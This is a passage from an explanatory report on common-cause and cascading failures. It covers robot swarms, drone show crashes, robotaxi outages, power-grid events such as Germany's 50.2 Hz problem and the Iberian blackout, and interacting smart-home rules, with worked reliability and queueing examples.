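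Even the figure of 87.9 seconds is uncertain. Recovery time had a standard deviation of 417 seconds over ten runs, so a conventional 95% confidence interval for its mean runs from about 580 to 1,180 seconds. For a 40-robot swarm, the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 at the lower end of that interval and 0.26 at the upper end.

The model is pessimistic because it assumes that every failure is the worst kind, in which the robot stalls but keeps signalling. The 8-hour figure covers all failures, many of which would leave a robot dead and harmless. If only one in three were the worst kind, stalled robots would appear as rarely as in the 24-hour calculation.

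It is optimistic in two other respects. The reliability covers a single recovery period, about 15 minutes for ten robots. A mission of several hours contains many such periods, and the group may start each one with fewer robots. The formula also assumes that robots fail independently. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that the e-puck's battery connector made it less reliable than other robots, and every e-puck has the same connector. A shared weakness like that can stop several robots at once, which is very unlikely under the formula.

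So the numbers in the table are rough, and a safety case should not quote them for any other swarm. It is more certain that reliability falls as the swarm grows. Replacing 87.9 seconds per robot with 38.7, the figure for complete failures, gives a reliability of 0.94 for 40 robots but only 0.27 for 100. Anchoring makes the decline start at a much smaller swarm size, but some decline occurs whenever a group has to travel together, needs a fixed share of its members and takes longer to recover as it grows.

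### Are swarms robust by default?

In 2005, Winfield and Nembrini concluded that robot swarms deserve their reputation for robustness, and that this fault tolerance "comes for free" with the approach. In 2013, Bjerknes and Winfield challenged the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default. They correctly argued that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but it does not show that other swarms behave the same way. Their model covers only team work, in which the result depends on robots interacting, and not parallel work, in which any robot could do the whole job alone and the others only speed it up.

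When robots work in parallel, having many of them can make up for failures. In *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026), a fifth of the simulated patrol robots failed partway through a mission, and the rest divided up the area again and carried on. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (Amir and Bruckstein, 2019) proves a stronger result for robots that enter an unknown building one at a time until one has settled in every location. For a large number of locations n, the job almost certainly takes no more than about 8n/(1 − c) units of time, where c runs from 0 (no crashes) towards 1 (nearly every robot crashes). At c = 0.5, this limit is twice what it would be without crashes. In one simulation with 62 locations, 56% of the robots that entered were lost, and the others still finished the job.

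The proof assumes that crashed robots never block the way, settled robots never crash, and replacements never run out, conditions that did not hold for the e-pucks. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) shows what can happen when failed robots do block the way. In its simulations, robots carried items from three sites back to a base. In an open arena with ten robots, each healthy robot typically collected 10 items when nothing failed and 11 when 60% of the group had failing motors. In narrow corridors, however, stalled robots could block the route.

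The robots were even more vulnerable when they had no positioning system and could move only while a chain of neighbours linked them to the base. Ten such robots in the corridor layout typically collected four items each. When two of the ten had failing motors, the healthy ones typically collected none. Twenty robots with the same share of failures still collected five each, as many as with no failures, so the larger group tolerated faults better in this setup.

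O'Keeffe also tested the obvious remedy for anchoring, shutting down faulty robots and sending in replacements. The shut-down robots became obstacles. Working robots spent longer near them while finding a way round, so they were more likely to fail there too and enlarge the obstacle. Failures in such a group are therefore not independent, even if the robots share no defective part.

In *Split over n resource sharing problem*, Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026) compared one large robot that never fails with groups of smaller, less reliable robots that cover the same total floor area. When the simulated failure rate rose slowly with group size, robots in a group of 1,000 lasted about 150 time steps on average, and the group covered ground faster than the single robot throughout. Small groups started faster than the single robot but eventually fell behind it. When the failure rate rose more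 steeply, robots in the group of 1,000 lasted only about 20 steps on average, and the single robot overtook groups of every size.

Teamwork can scale well even when some robots fail. *Particle robotics based on statistical mechanics of loosely coupled components* (Li, Batra and colleagues, 2019) describes disc-shaped units that can only expand and contract. Magnets hold the units together, and each one times its pulses by the brightness of the light it senses, which moves the whole cluster towards the light. In simulations with 20% of the units dead, clusters of 10 to 10,000 units kept between 48% and 60% of their normal speed. The working units have to drag the dead ones along, but they do not steer by them. Larger clusters were also more predictable, although those of 1,000 or more units sometimes shed groups of units.

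A failed robot's effect on the swarm depends on whether working robots keep responding to it, which in turn depends on the signal they use. If they do keep responding, even a complete failure can be dangerous. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated groups of 25 to 60 robots that use cameras to keep a set distance from the neighbours they see. When some of the robots were stuck, the others clustered around them and were slow to agree on a direction, if they agreed at all. Larger groups appeared to suffer more from the same percentage of stuck robots. An e-puck that loses power stops flashing, so its neighbours stop responding to it, but to a camera, a robot with no power looks the same as one with only its motors dead. The "no effect" entry for total failure in Winfield and Nembrini's table would therefore be wrong for this swarm.

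Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that even swarms of fewer than 100 robots would need an active way to deal with failed members, which they likened to an immune response. Timmis, Ismail, Bjerknes and colleagues later proposed such a method, modelled on how the body walls off an infection, in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic System* (2016).

An assessor can test whether failed robots hinder the rest of a swarm by comparing a swarm that contains them with one that has had the same number of robots removed. Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, did this for 25 simulated warehouse robots that normally delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. Removing two robots cut deliveries to 35. Keeping two robots that could pick up items but not deliver them cut deliveries to 15, because the swarm had to deliver items in the order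 requested and each undelivered item held up the next. Three robots that could not communicate did not reduce deliveries, which totalled 40.

Milner and colleagues also call a swarm robust only if it loses a smaller share of its performance than of its robots. The light-seeking clusters fail this test because they lost at least 40% of their speed with 20% of their units dead. The warehouse swarm passed with one robot unable to deliver but failed with two. Anyone who claims that a swarm is robust therefore has to state the kind of failure, the number of failed robots and the size of the group.

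## Failures that strike many devices at once

A swarm has no leader to lose, but a single fault can still disable every robot in the same way if the robots share a weakness. Early advocates of swarm robotics argued that swarms have no such common-mode failure point. But the ten e-pucks that travel to a beacon share a battery connector design, a program and a reliance on infrared light. Strong sunlight contains a lot of infrared and could blind all ten at once.

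A shared cause can make it far more likely that many devices fail at once, as an invented example shows. Each of 500 drones has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling during a show. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fall in the same show is about one in six billion. But if, in one show in 1,000, the crew loads bad data onto every drone and dozens collide and fall, that chance rises to about one in 1,000. Buying more reliable drones would barely reduce it, because the bad data causes the collisions.

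All the incidents below involve fleets or scripted formations, although investigators and journalists often call the drone shows swarms. Devices in fleets and scripted formations share more than those in swarms do. Self-organising swarms have no comparable record of accidents or safe operation.

### Listing what the devices share

An assessor can search for common causes by listing everything that all the devices depend on, then asking what the group would do if each item were wrong, slow or absent. The answers usually differ, as in this partial list for drone shows and robotaxis:

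| Shared item | If it is wrong | If it is slow | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight plan or map | Every device follows the same bad plan | Some devices have the new version and others the old one | Devices cannot start, or they use an old plan |
| Satellite positioning | The whole group is in the wrong place | Drones correct their positions too late to stay apart | Drones cannot hold formation |
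| Radio link | Devices act on false commands | A command to stop arrives late | Many devices start their fallback at the same moment |
| Remote staff | Many cars get the same bad advice | Cars wait in traffic | Cars that need advice stay where they are |

A list of possible causes of simultaneous failure should include the surroundings, because every drone in a show flies in much the same wind. It should also include the safety measures. If a limit or an alarm relies on the same data as the behaviour it is supposed to check, one error can make both fail.

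### Orlando: wrong data

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements set up 500 drones for a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off, some of them collided and fell. One flew into the audience and hit a 7-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, describes the preparations for a 500-drone show. About five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show, then rebooted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed faults, so the crew removed them. When the others took off, their layers did not rise evenly. The crew had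 not sent the file with the final flight paths. As the drones moved towards their first picture, they changed position and height and collided.

In its final findings, reported in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the NTSB put more weight on where the software placed the show. The centre point in the software was about 5 metres from the intended one, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the real launch site. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

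The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The displacement grows with distance from the pivot, so an error that may look small on a screen moves a point 150 metres away by about 18 metres.

The drones had a geofence, a software boundary that they must not cross. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. The heading error did more damage. The fence took its heading from the show file, so the error moved the fence towards the audience along with the show. Someone could have caught the error by measuring the distance on the ground between the spectators and the fence.

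WDBO also reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently checking the critical settings, so any of these separate mistakes could go straight from one laptop to hundreds of drones. The company has since added more preparation time, extra pilot training and a check by a chief pilot or second-in-command before launch. A drone-show waiver from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), similarly requires a second certificated pilot to agree to the final show plan and the checklist. Such a check is much stronger if the second pilot measures the launch site separately, because two people reading the same laptop can agree on the same wrong number.

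After the collisions, the pilot had to choose between pausing the show and letting it continue. He told investigators that continuing was safer, given the steps involved in pausing, the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air and the paths they were due to fly. The remaining drones finished and landed without further incident, but this does not prove him right, since they were presumably still flying with the wrong heading, 18 metres too close to the crowd. He had to make the decision during an emergency, but because the show was scripted, an operator could decide beforehand whether pausing or continuing is safer for each part.

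### Sydney and Melbourne: radio and wind

When 89 drones came down during a show in Sydney, the crew made the opposite choice. The pilots stopped the show, held the other drones in place and brought them back safely, according to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm*. Skymagic was flying about a thousand drones at Cockle Bay that evening, 25 May 2026, as part of the Vivid Sydney festival. DroneXL (2026) counted 83 of the fallen drones in the water and six on the boardwalk, with no injuries. The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

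Skymagic, the operator, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off, which reportedly made part of the fleet begin failsafe landings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. The ATSB (2026) lists the accident under both data-link problems and collision with terrain. This fits Skymagic's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

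*Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) calls the event a cascading failure. If Skymagic is right, it was mainly a common-cause failure, because the same radio disturbance affected each drone directly and no drone had to bring down another. The difference matters for prevention because more space between drones can stop a chain of collisions but doesn't protect drones that all lose the same radio signal.

According to the operator, the drones that landed were also doing what their designers intended. Landing may be sensible for one drone over open water, but it is riskier for dozens at once beside a public boardwalk. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, an article by Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, argues that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and talk much less about what an aircraft should do after one.

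A fallback can also fail in many devices at once. At a Fourth of July show over Angle Lake in Washington State, 55 of 200 drones fell. The operator's chief executive, who was also the pilot, said the drones were programmed to return to their launch point if they lost the signal, but they did not, according to FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*. All 200 presumably had the same fallback program, so testing one drone might have revealed a weakness in all of them, but only if the test reproduced the conditions of the show.

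The ATSB's completed investigation of an earlier accident, in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, found that wind was the common cause (*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, 2025). The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 15.6 knots. Shortly before launch, the crew measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level but took no reading at the altitude of the show, where the wind reached more than twice the limit. The ground computer displayed the wind speed at the drones but gave no warning when it exceeded the limit, and the pilot did not know about the display.

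The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. They relied on each drone being in the right place at the right time, which the wind made impossible. Mixing models from the same manufacturer would not have helped, because they all had the same wind limit.

Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 of the 500 showed errors for being out of position, and another 78 did so over the next 30 seconds. The formation then moved automatically towards the show area, although about a quarter of its drones had shown these errors. Independent faults would rarely affect so many drones within a minute. A rule that kept the formation near the launch site if, say, more than 20 drones were out of position would have stopped it from entering the stronger wind. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide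 whether to continue, as well as test flights by single drones to measure the wind.

About a minute and a half after giving the launch command, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position. His first attempt had failed because he had not selected any drones to receive the command. The second reached every drone that was still connected, but the drones could not hold position in that wind. Within about a minute, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones, and 427 ended up in the harbour. The same command saved most of the drones in Sydney, so the right emergency command depends on which shared item has failed.

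### Wuhan: a fleet that stopped in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cause was still under investigation the next day. The closest the company came to an explanation was an automated message in one car that cited a "network issue".

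The passenger who heard that message, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered and that the message came about half an hour after the car stopped. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of passing traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a journey that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. No injuries were reported, but online videos showed other drivers rear-ending some stopped robotaxis.

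"System failure" is too vague to establish which shared item failed, or whether it was wrong, slow or absent. Lu's car later moved off the carriageway, which suggests that it could still drive and lacked permission or instructions rather than working wheels or brakes. Whatever the cause, the number of stopped cars matters, as it did for the robots stopped in a doorway. A hundred cars stopping at once can also overwhelm customer service, emergency lines and recovery crews.

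### San Francisco: help that came too slowly

Waymo has published a fuller explanation of a similar problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff send advice, and the car decides how to proceed.

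Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that some cars had blocked emergency vehicles, and tow-truck operators reported spending hours removing them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

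Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, so 7,000 crossings is an average of about seven per car. The figure is good evidence that the driving software could handle dark signals, but it can't show how large the backlog was because it counts only the crossings that succeeded. Waymo's account omits how many cars stalled, how many requests they made and how long they waited.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a safety measure, and they had worked in smaller outages. A small team can normally help a large fleet because cars encounter confusing situations at different times. Because of the power cut, hundreds of cars needed confirmation at the same time.

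### A queue for remote help

A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a service can become overloaded. Its numbers are invented, except for the fleet size of 1,000 cars. Thirty staff each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. A car drives until it needs advice, then stops until it gets an answer.

If each car needs advice once every 40 minutes of driving, the fleet makes about 24 requests a minute. A car waits about two seconds on average before someone starts on its request. At any moment about 24 cars are stopped, and someone is already working on an answer for nearly all of them.

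Now suppose that an outage makes each car ask every 20 minutes. If the whole fleet kept driving, it would make 50 requests a minute, which is 20 more than the staff can clear. The queue grows, but cars in the queue make no new requests, so it stops growing when the cars still driving make exactly 30 requests a minute. If D is the number of cars driving,

D / 20 = 30, so D = 600

The other 400 cars are standing. The staff clear 30 a minute, so each car stands for about 13 minutes after every 20 minutes of driving. The same calculation for other rates gives:

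| Driving time between requests | Cars standing | Time standing per request |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 24 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 13 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 700 | 23 minutes |

Doubling the number of requests per car therefore leaves about 16 times as many cars standing. The backlog starts to grow when each car sends requests more often than about once every 32 minutes, and a manager who had seen only ordinary days would have little warning. The backlog builds faster than it clears. Just over 100 cars would be standing five minutes after the change, and about 260 after 20 minutes. If the request rate returned to normal once 400 cars were standing, staff would need nearly 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

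A growing fleet can overload staff in the same way without an outage. With the same 30 staff, a fleet of 2,000 cars would have 800 stopped even if each car asked staff only once every 40 minutes. Waymo, which plans a far larger fleet, said after the outage that it was changing its confirmation rules to suit its current scale.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats the cars as separate. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A car that has received its answer still cannot move if the car in front is waiting for one, and blocked cars may need advice of their own. If these extra requests cut the interval from 20 minutes to 10, the number of standing cars would rise from 400 to 700. Smith suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles every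 request as a separate problem. He also speculates that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

An operator can add staff or reduce the number of requests. With 60 staff in the 20-minute example, only about 48 cars would be stopped, but most of the staff would have little to do on ordinary days. Waymo chose to reduce requests by sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That information is then another shared item, and the same three questions apply to it. If it arrives 20 minutes late, for example, requests will spike before the cars can use it.

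None of this helps a car that cannot reach the staff. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with Waymo's remote operations centres. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation, but both could have happened. Either way, one power cut can increase the need for remote help while removing the means of asking for it. An assessor who has listed what the cars share therefore also has to check what each item depends on, which for radio masts, traffic lights and control centres includes the power grid.

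## Chain reactions in power grids and connected buildings

The San Francisco power cut caused hundreds of robotaxis, all belonging to one company, to request help at once. Devices on a power grid have many owners and rarely exchange messages, but they can also act together because they measure the same voltage or frequency, receive the same price signal, or have clocks set to the same time.

Mains electricity in continental Europe alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz). The grid's large generators turn in step, so the frequency is practically the same everywhere. It rises when generators supply more power than consumers use, and falls when they supply less. A solar panel in Bavaria can therefore react within a second to the loss of a cable in Italy. Voltage varies more from place to place. It tends to rise when lines carry little power, and dips briefly during a nearby short circuit.

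Clocks and prices can also make devices act at the same time. Traders sell electricity in fixed blocks of time, so power stations change their output when one block ends and the next begins. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014), a position paper from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes frequency deviations of up to 0.15 Hz in the ten minutes around the change of the hour. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that solar plants can cut output rapidly when the price falls below zero, which stresses the grid.

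Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of Smart Thermostats in the Transition to Electrified Heating*, found that the default schedules on smart thermostats let homes cool at night and then heat them all up again at about the same time in the morning. The schedules save energy in each home, but with electric heating they create a shared peak in electricity demand.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

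Until 2011, German rules required small solar plants to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The inverter, which converts a panel's direct current to alternating current, disconnects the plant. The rule made sense locally because a distribution company wants every source of power off a line before switching it back on after a fault. According to ENTSO-E, disconnecting at a small frequency deviation was the cheapest way to achieve this. It also reduced the risk that panels would keep a cut-off part of the network live while people worked on it.

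The rule became dangerous when there were hundreds of thousands of panels. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power could shut down at once on a sunny day, while the European grid's reserves could cover the loss of only 3 GW. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) gave a higher figure of 14 GW for the German capacity with this setting.

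A surplus of power can turn into a shortage. In a simplified example, a cable exporting 2 GW fails, leaving the grid with 2 GW too much and raising the frequency. If the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz and 9 GW of solar power disconnects, the grid is 7 GW short. ENTSO-E's simulations of a similar case removed a 2 GW cable at a time of low demand, when the frequency was already 0.1 Hz high. Solar plants disconnected at 50.2 Hz, and the frequency fell below 49.8 Hz, where other small generators disconnect. It kept falling to about 49 Hz, at which point the grid automatically cuts off consumers.

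The frequency had already exceeded 50.2 Hz in parts of Europe in 2003 and 2006. On 4 November 2006, the continental grid split into three areas, and in the area with surplus power, wind farms disconnected and reconnected outside operators' control. ENTSO-E wrote in 2012 that, with the solar capacity added since then, the same event would have ended in a total blackout. But the split happened at about 10 p.m., when solar panels produce nothing, so the warning applies only to a similar event in daylight.

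Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) made a similar objection to the 2014 simulations in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the German government. Low demand usually occurs at night, so combining it with high solar output overstates the risk. A worst case also doesn't show how many hours a year the grid is in danger. Döring and colleagues instead modelled demand and output for every hour of a year.

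### How Germany repaired it

The best repair was to replace the single threshold with a curve, so that an inverter reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises. Many older inverters could not do this. The ordinance that governed the work, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), kept an abrupt cut-off for these inverters but varied the threshold between plants. It assigned small plants one of 16 values between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, so that each value covered an equal share of the capacity in a region. An inverter also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to stop it from switching on and off repeatedly.

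If the 9 GW were spread evenly over the 16 values, about 0.56 GW would disconnect at each one. In the example of the failed cable, the first four steps would remove 2.25 GW, turning a surplus of 2 GW into a shortage of only 0.25 GW. The frequency would stop rising at about 50.4 Hz, and the other 6.75 GW would stay connected. Each inverter would still switch off abruptly, but their combined output would fall almost as smoothly as if each one reduced its power gradually as the frequency rose.

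Changing a setting was simple but usually required a site visit. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German grid technology forum FNN, planned for 315,000 plants at 8,500 to 11,000 a month, with an estimated cost of €65 million to €175 million. According to Döring and colleagues, the programme was complete by the end of 2018 and had covered about 500,000 solar plants.

A second programme dealt with low frequency. BMWi reports that 27 GW of wind, biomass and other plants would have shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This was worse than the solar problem in one respect, because those plants would have disconnected when the grid was already short of power.

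ENTSO-E argued that such work pays for itself. It estimated that correcting all 46 GW of unsuitable plants in continental Europe would cost €161 million. A blackout of a tenth of consumers would cost about €880 million an hour, so a four-hour blackout once in 20 years would cost an average of €1.76 billion per decade. The weak point in this estimate is that it assumes a blackout every time the reserves run out. ENTSO-E expected them to run out once in 20 years, but said this would not always lead to a blackout. Even if only one such event in ten did, the expected saving of €176 million per decade would still exceed the cost.

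### Data centres that count to three

Large consumers can also disconnect together. On the evening of 10 July 2024, part of a power line failed in an area of Virginia with many data centres. The grid's operators then saw an unexpected loss of about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, all of it from data centres. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, traced most of the loss to an interaction between two automatic systems.

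One system, on the grid, used switches to disconnect a line after a short circuit and then reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The switches at each end of this line were set to try reconnecting three times. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, although the first attempts at the two ends coincided and caused only one. Including the original, there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and reduced the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal.

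The other system belonged to the data centres. Batteries or flywheels keep the computers running through a dip in voltage, and many sites return to grid power as soon as the dip ends. But some sites also count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch to their backup supply until somebody reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

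The grid coped. Its frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, rose by only 0.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back down by disconnecting equipment that supports it. Each data centre also kept its computers running, as its owner wanted. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues that the data centres disconnected from the grid together because companies had copied designs from one site to the next.

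PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports two more losses of demand, about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, its largest ever. In the 2026 event, a single line failed and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected. That raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The initial loss was a common-cause failure, and the rest was a cascade. Data centres able to tolerate the voltage dip from the line failure would prevent both, while data centres able to tolerate only high voltage would prevent just the cascade.

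In a later review, NERC (2026) found that cryptocurrency mines behave similarly. US regulators have ordered mandatory standards for such computing loads, with the first due by 31 December 2026. PJM does not expect the rules on how much disturbance a site must tolerate until 2027.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, generators disconnected in a cascade that blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. They disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised it further. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises the final report of a 49-member expert panel, calls the event the first of its kind.

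The mechanism depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts production to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, and if it disconnects, it absorbs none. In both cases the voltage rises, just when the grid may need the plant to absorb more.

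Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the panel's findings. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid began to oscillate twice. Operators stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage began to climb. The generators then disconnected in three main steps, which ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) sets out:

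| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces, including Segovia and Seville |

The second step came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second later. Two seconds after that, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but staff had to switch it on by hand and did not have time.

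The voltage thresholds left very little room for error. Most of Europe limits its 400-kilovolt grid to 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so some plants could be allowed to disconnect at a voltage still within the grid's limits. The panel also found that some plants had disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some had disconnected instantly, without allowing time for a brief peak to pass.

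The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They cut off consumers when the frequency falls, which helps when there is too little power. The problem here was high voltage, and cutting off consumers tends to raise the voltage because the lines then carry less power.

Rooftop solar panels contributed to this, though nobody can measure by how much with any accuracy. In the minute before the first large loss, the net demand of local distribution networks rose by about 317 MW. Some of the increase came from small solar systems that disconnected because of high voltage, so the homes they supplied drew more power from the grid. Higher voltage also makes some appliances use more power, so the rest of the increase is harder to attribute. The increase was small compared with the 2,010 MW in the table, but it came first, while the voltage was still rising towards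 the generators' limits.

Distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, according to pv magazine. The panel relied on data volunteered by two inverter manufacturers, and Enlit reports that the panel could not investigate the small systems in depth. An earlier warning came on 24 July 2021, when Spain and Portugal briefly separated from the European grid. New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July* reports that an estimated 3.8 GW of small and medium-sized generation disconnected itself. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, said then that preventing such disconnections was essential and that authorities should monitor compliance.

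*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects some commentators' claims that the blackout was caused by renewable energy or by a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. It quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronisation with the European grid even with much more inertia. Renewable plants could control voltage, but Spanish rules had not required them to do so.

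### How overload spreads

The best-known kind of grid cascade comes from overload. Suppose ten identical power lines each carry 80 units and can carry at most 95 (the figures are invented). If one fails, the other nine share the total of 800 and carry 88.9 each, which is within their limit. If a second line fails, the remaining eight must carry 100 each, so they all fail.

| Lines still working | Load on each, starting from 80 | Load on each, starting from 75 |
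|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 75 |
| 9 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 100 (all fail) | 93.8 |
| 7 | – | 107.1 (all fail) |

Reducing the starting load by about 6% allows the group to survive one more failure. An operator could also cut total demand from 800 to 760 after the first loss, which would leave eight lines carrying exactly 95 each after the second. The danger is easy to miss after the first loss because every remaining line is working within its limit. An assessor therefore needs to check what the next failure would do, as well as whether the system survived the last one.

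Real lines share load according to their electrical properties, not equally, so one line may take most of the extra load and fail while others still have spare capacity. The example is useful for understanding margins but not for predicting where a real cascade would spread.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power grids and the communications networks that control them depend on each other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this kind of dependence by pairing every node in one network with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. One failure can therefore isolate other nodes, whose partners then fail and isolate more.

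For two random networks of the same kind, the fraction of nodes that still work at the end, S, satisfies

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

where p is the fraction that survives the initial damage and k is the average number of links per node. The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a connection to the working cluster in one network. It is squared because the node and its partner both need one.

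With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected cluster until random damage has removed 75% of its nodes, but the interdependent pair collapses at about 39%. The collapse is sudden. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and with slightly more damage practically none do.

Critics commonly object that such models leave out the physics of a grid. A node in the model fails when it is cut off, but the Spanish generators disconnected because of high voltage while they still had a path to the rest of the grid. A map of connections would not have revealed that risk. The model also treats every link between the networks as a weakness, although communications can help operators contain a failure. Korkali and colleagues (2017) also simulated the flow of power in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. In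 most of their cases, closer coupling between a grid and its communications made the pair less vulnerable.

The critical value of 39% is therefore not useful as a limit for a real grid, but power grids and communications networks do depend on each other. After the Iberian blackout, voice communications failed at distribution companies and power stations, which slowed the restoration of power. The panel recommended communications that can work for at least 24 hours without the grid or public telephone networks.

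### Rules that interact inside a building

Devices in a building can affect one another through heat, light, smoke or water. Suppose a home has two safety rules. When the system detects smoke, it opens a valve that supplies the sprinklers. When it detects water on the floor, it closes the main water valve to prevent a flood. In a fire, the sprinklers wet the floor, the leak sensor detects the water, and the system closes the main valve, which shuts off the sprinklers. Each rule is sensible alone, and neither refers to the other.

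Heat and light can link rules in the same way. A heater that starts before the owner comes home may warm the room enough to trigger a rule that opens the windows while the house is empty. A lamp may make a light sensor register daylight, which turns off the night-time security setting. These chains can happen without an attacker, though a burglar could exploit them.

Some tools search for such chains automatically. Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, analysed 185 apps for a home automation platform, found 162 hidden chains between them, and rated 37 of the chains highly risky. Many of these possible interactions would depend on the layout of the home, since a heater in the bedroom may never affect a thermometer in the kitchen.

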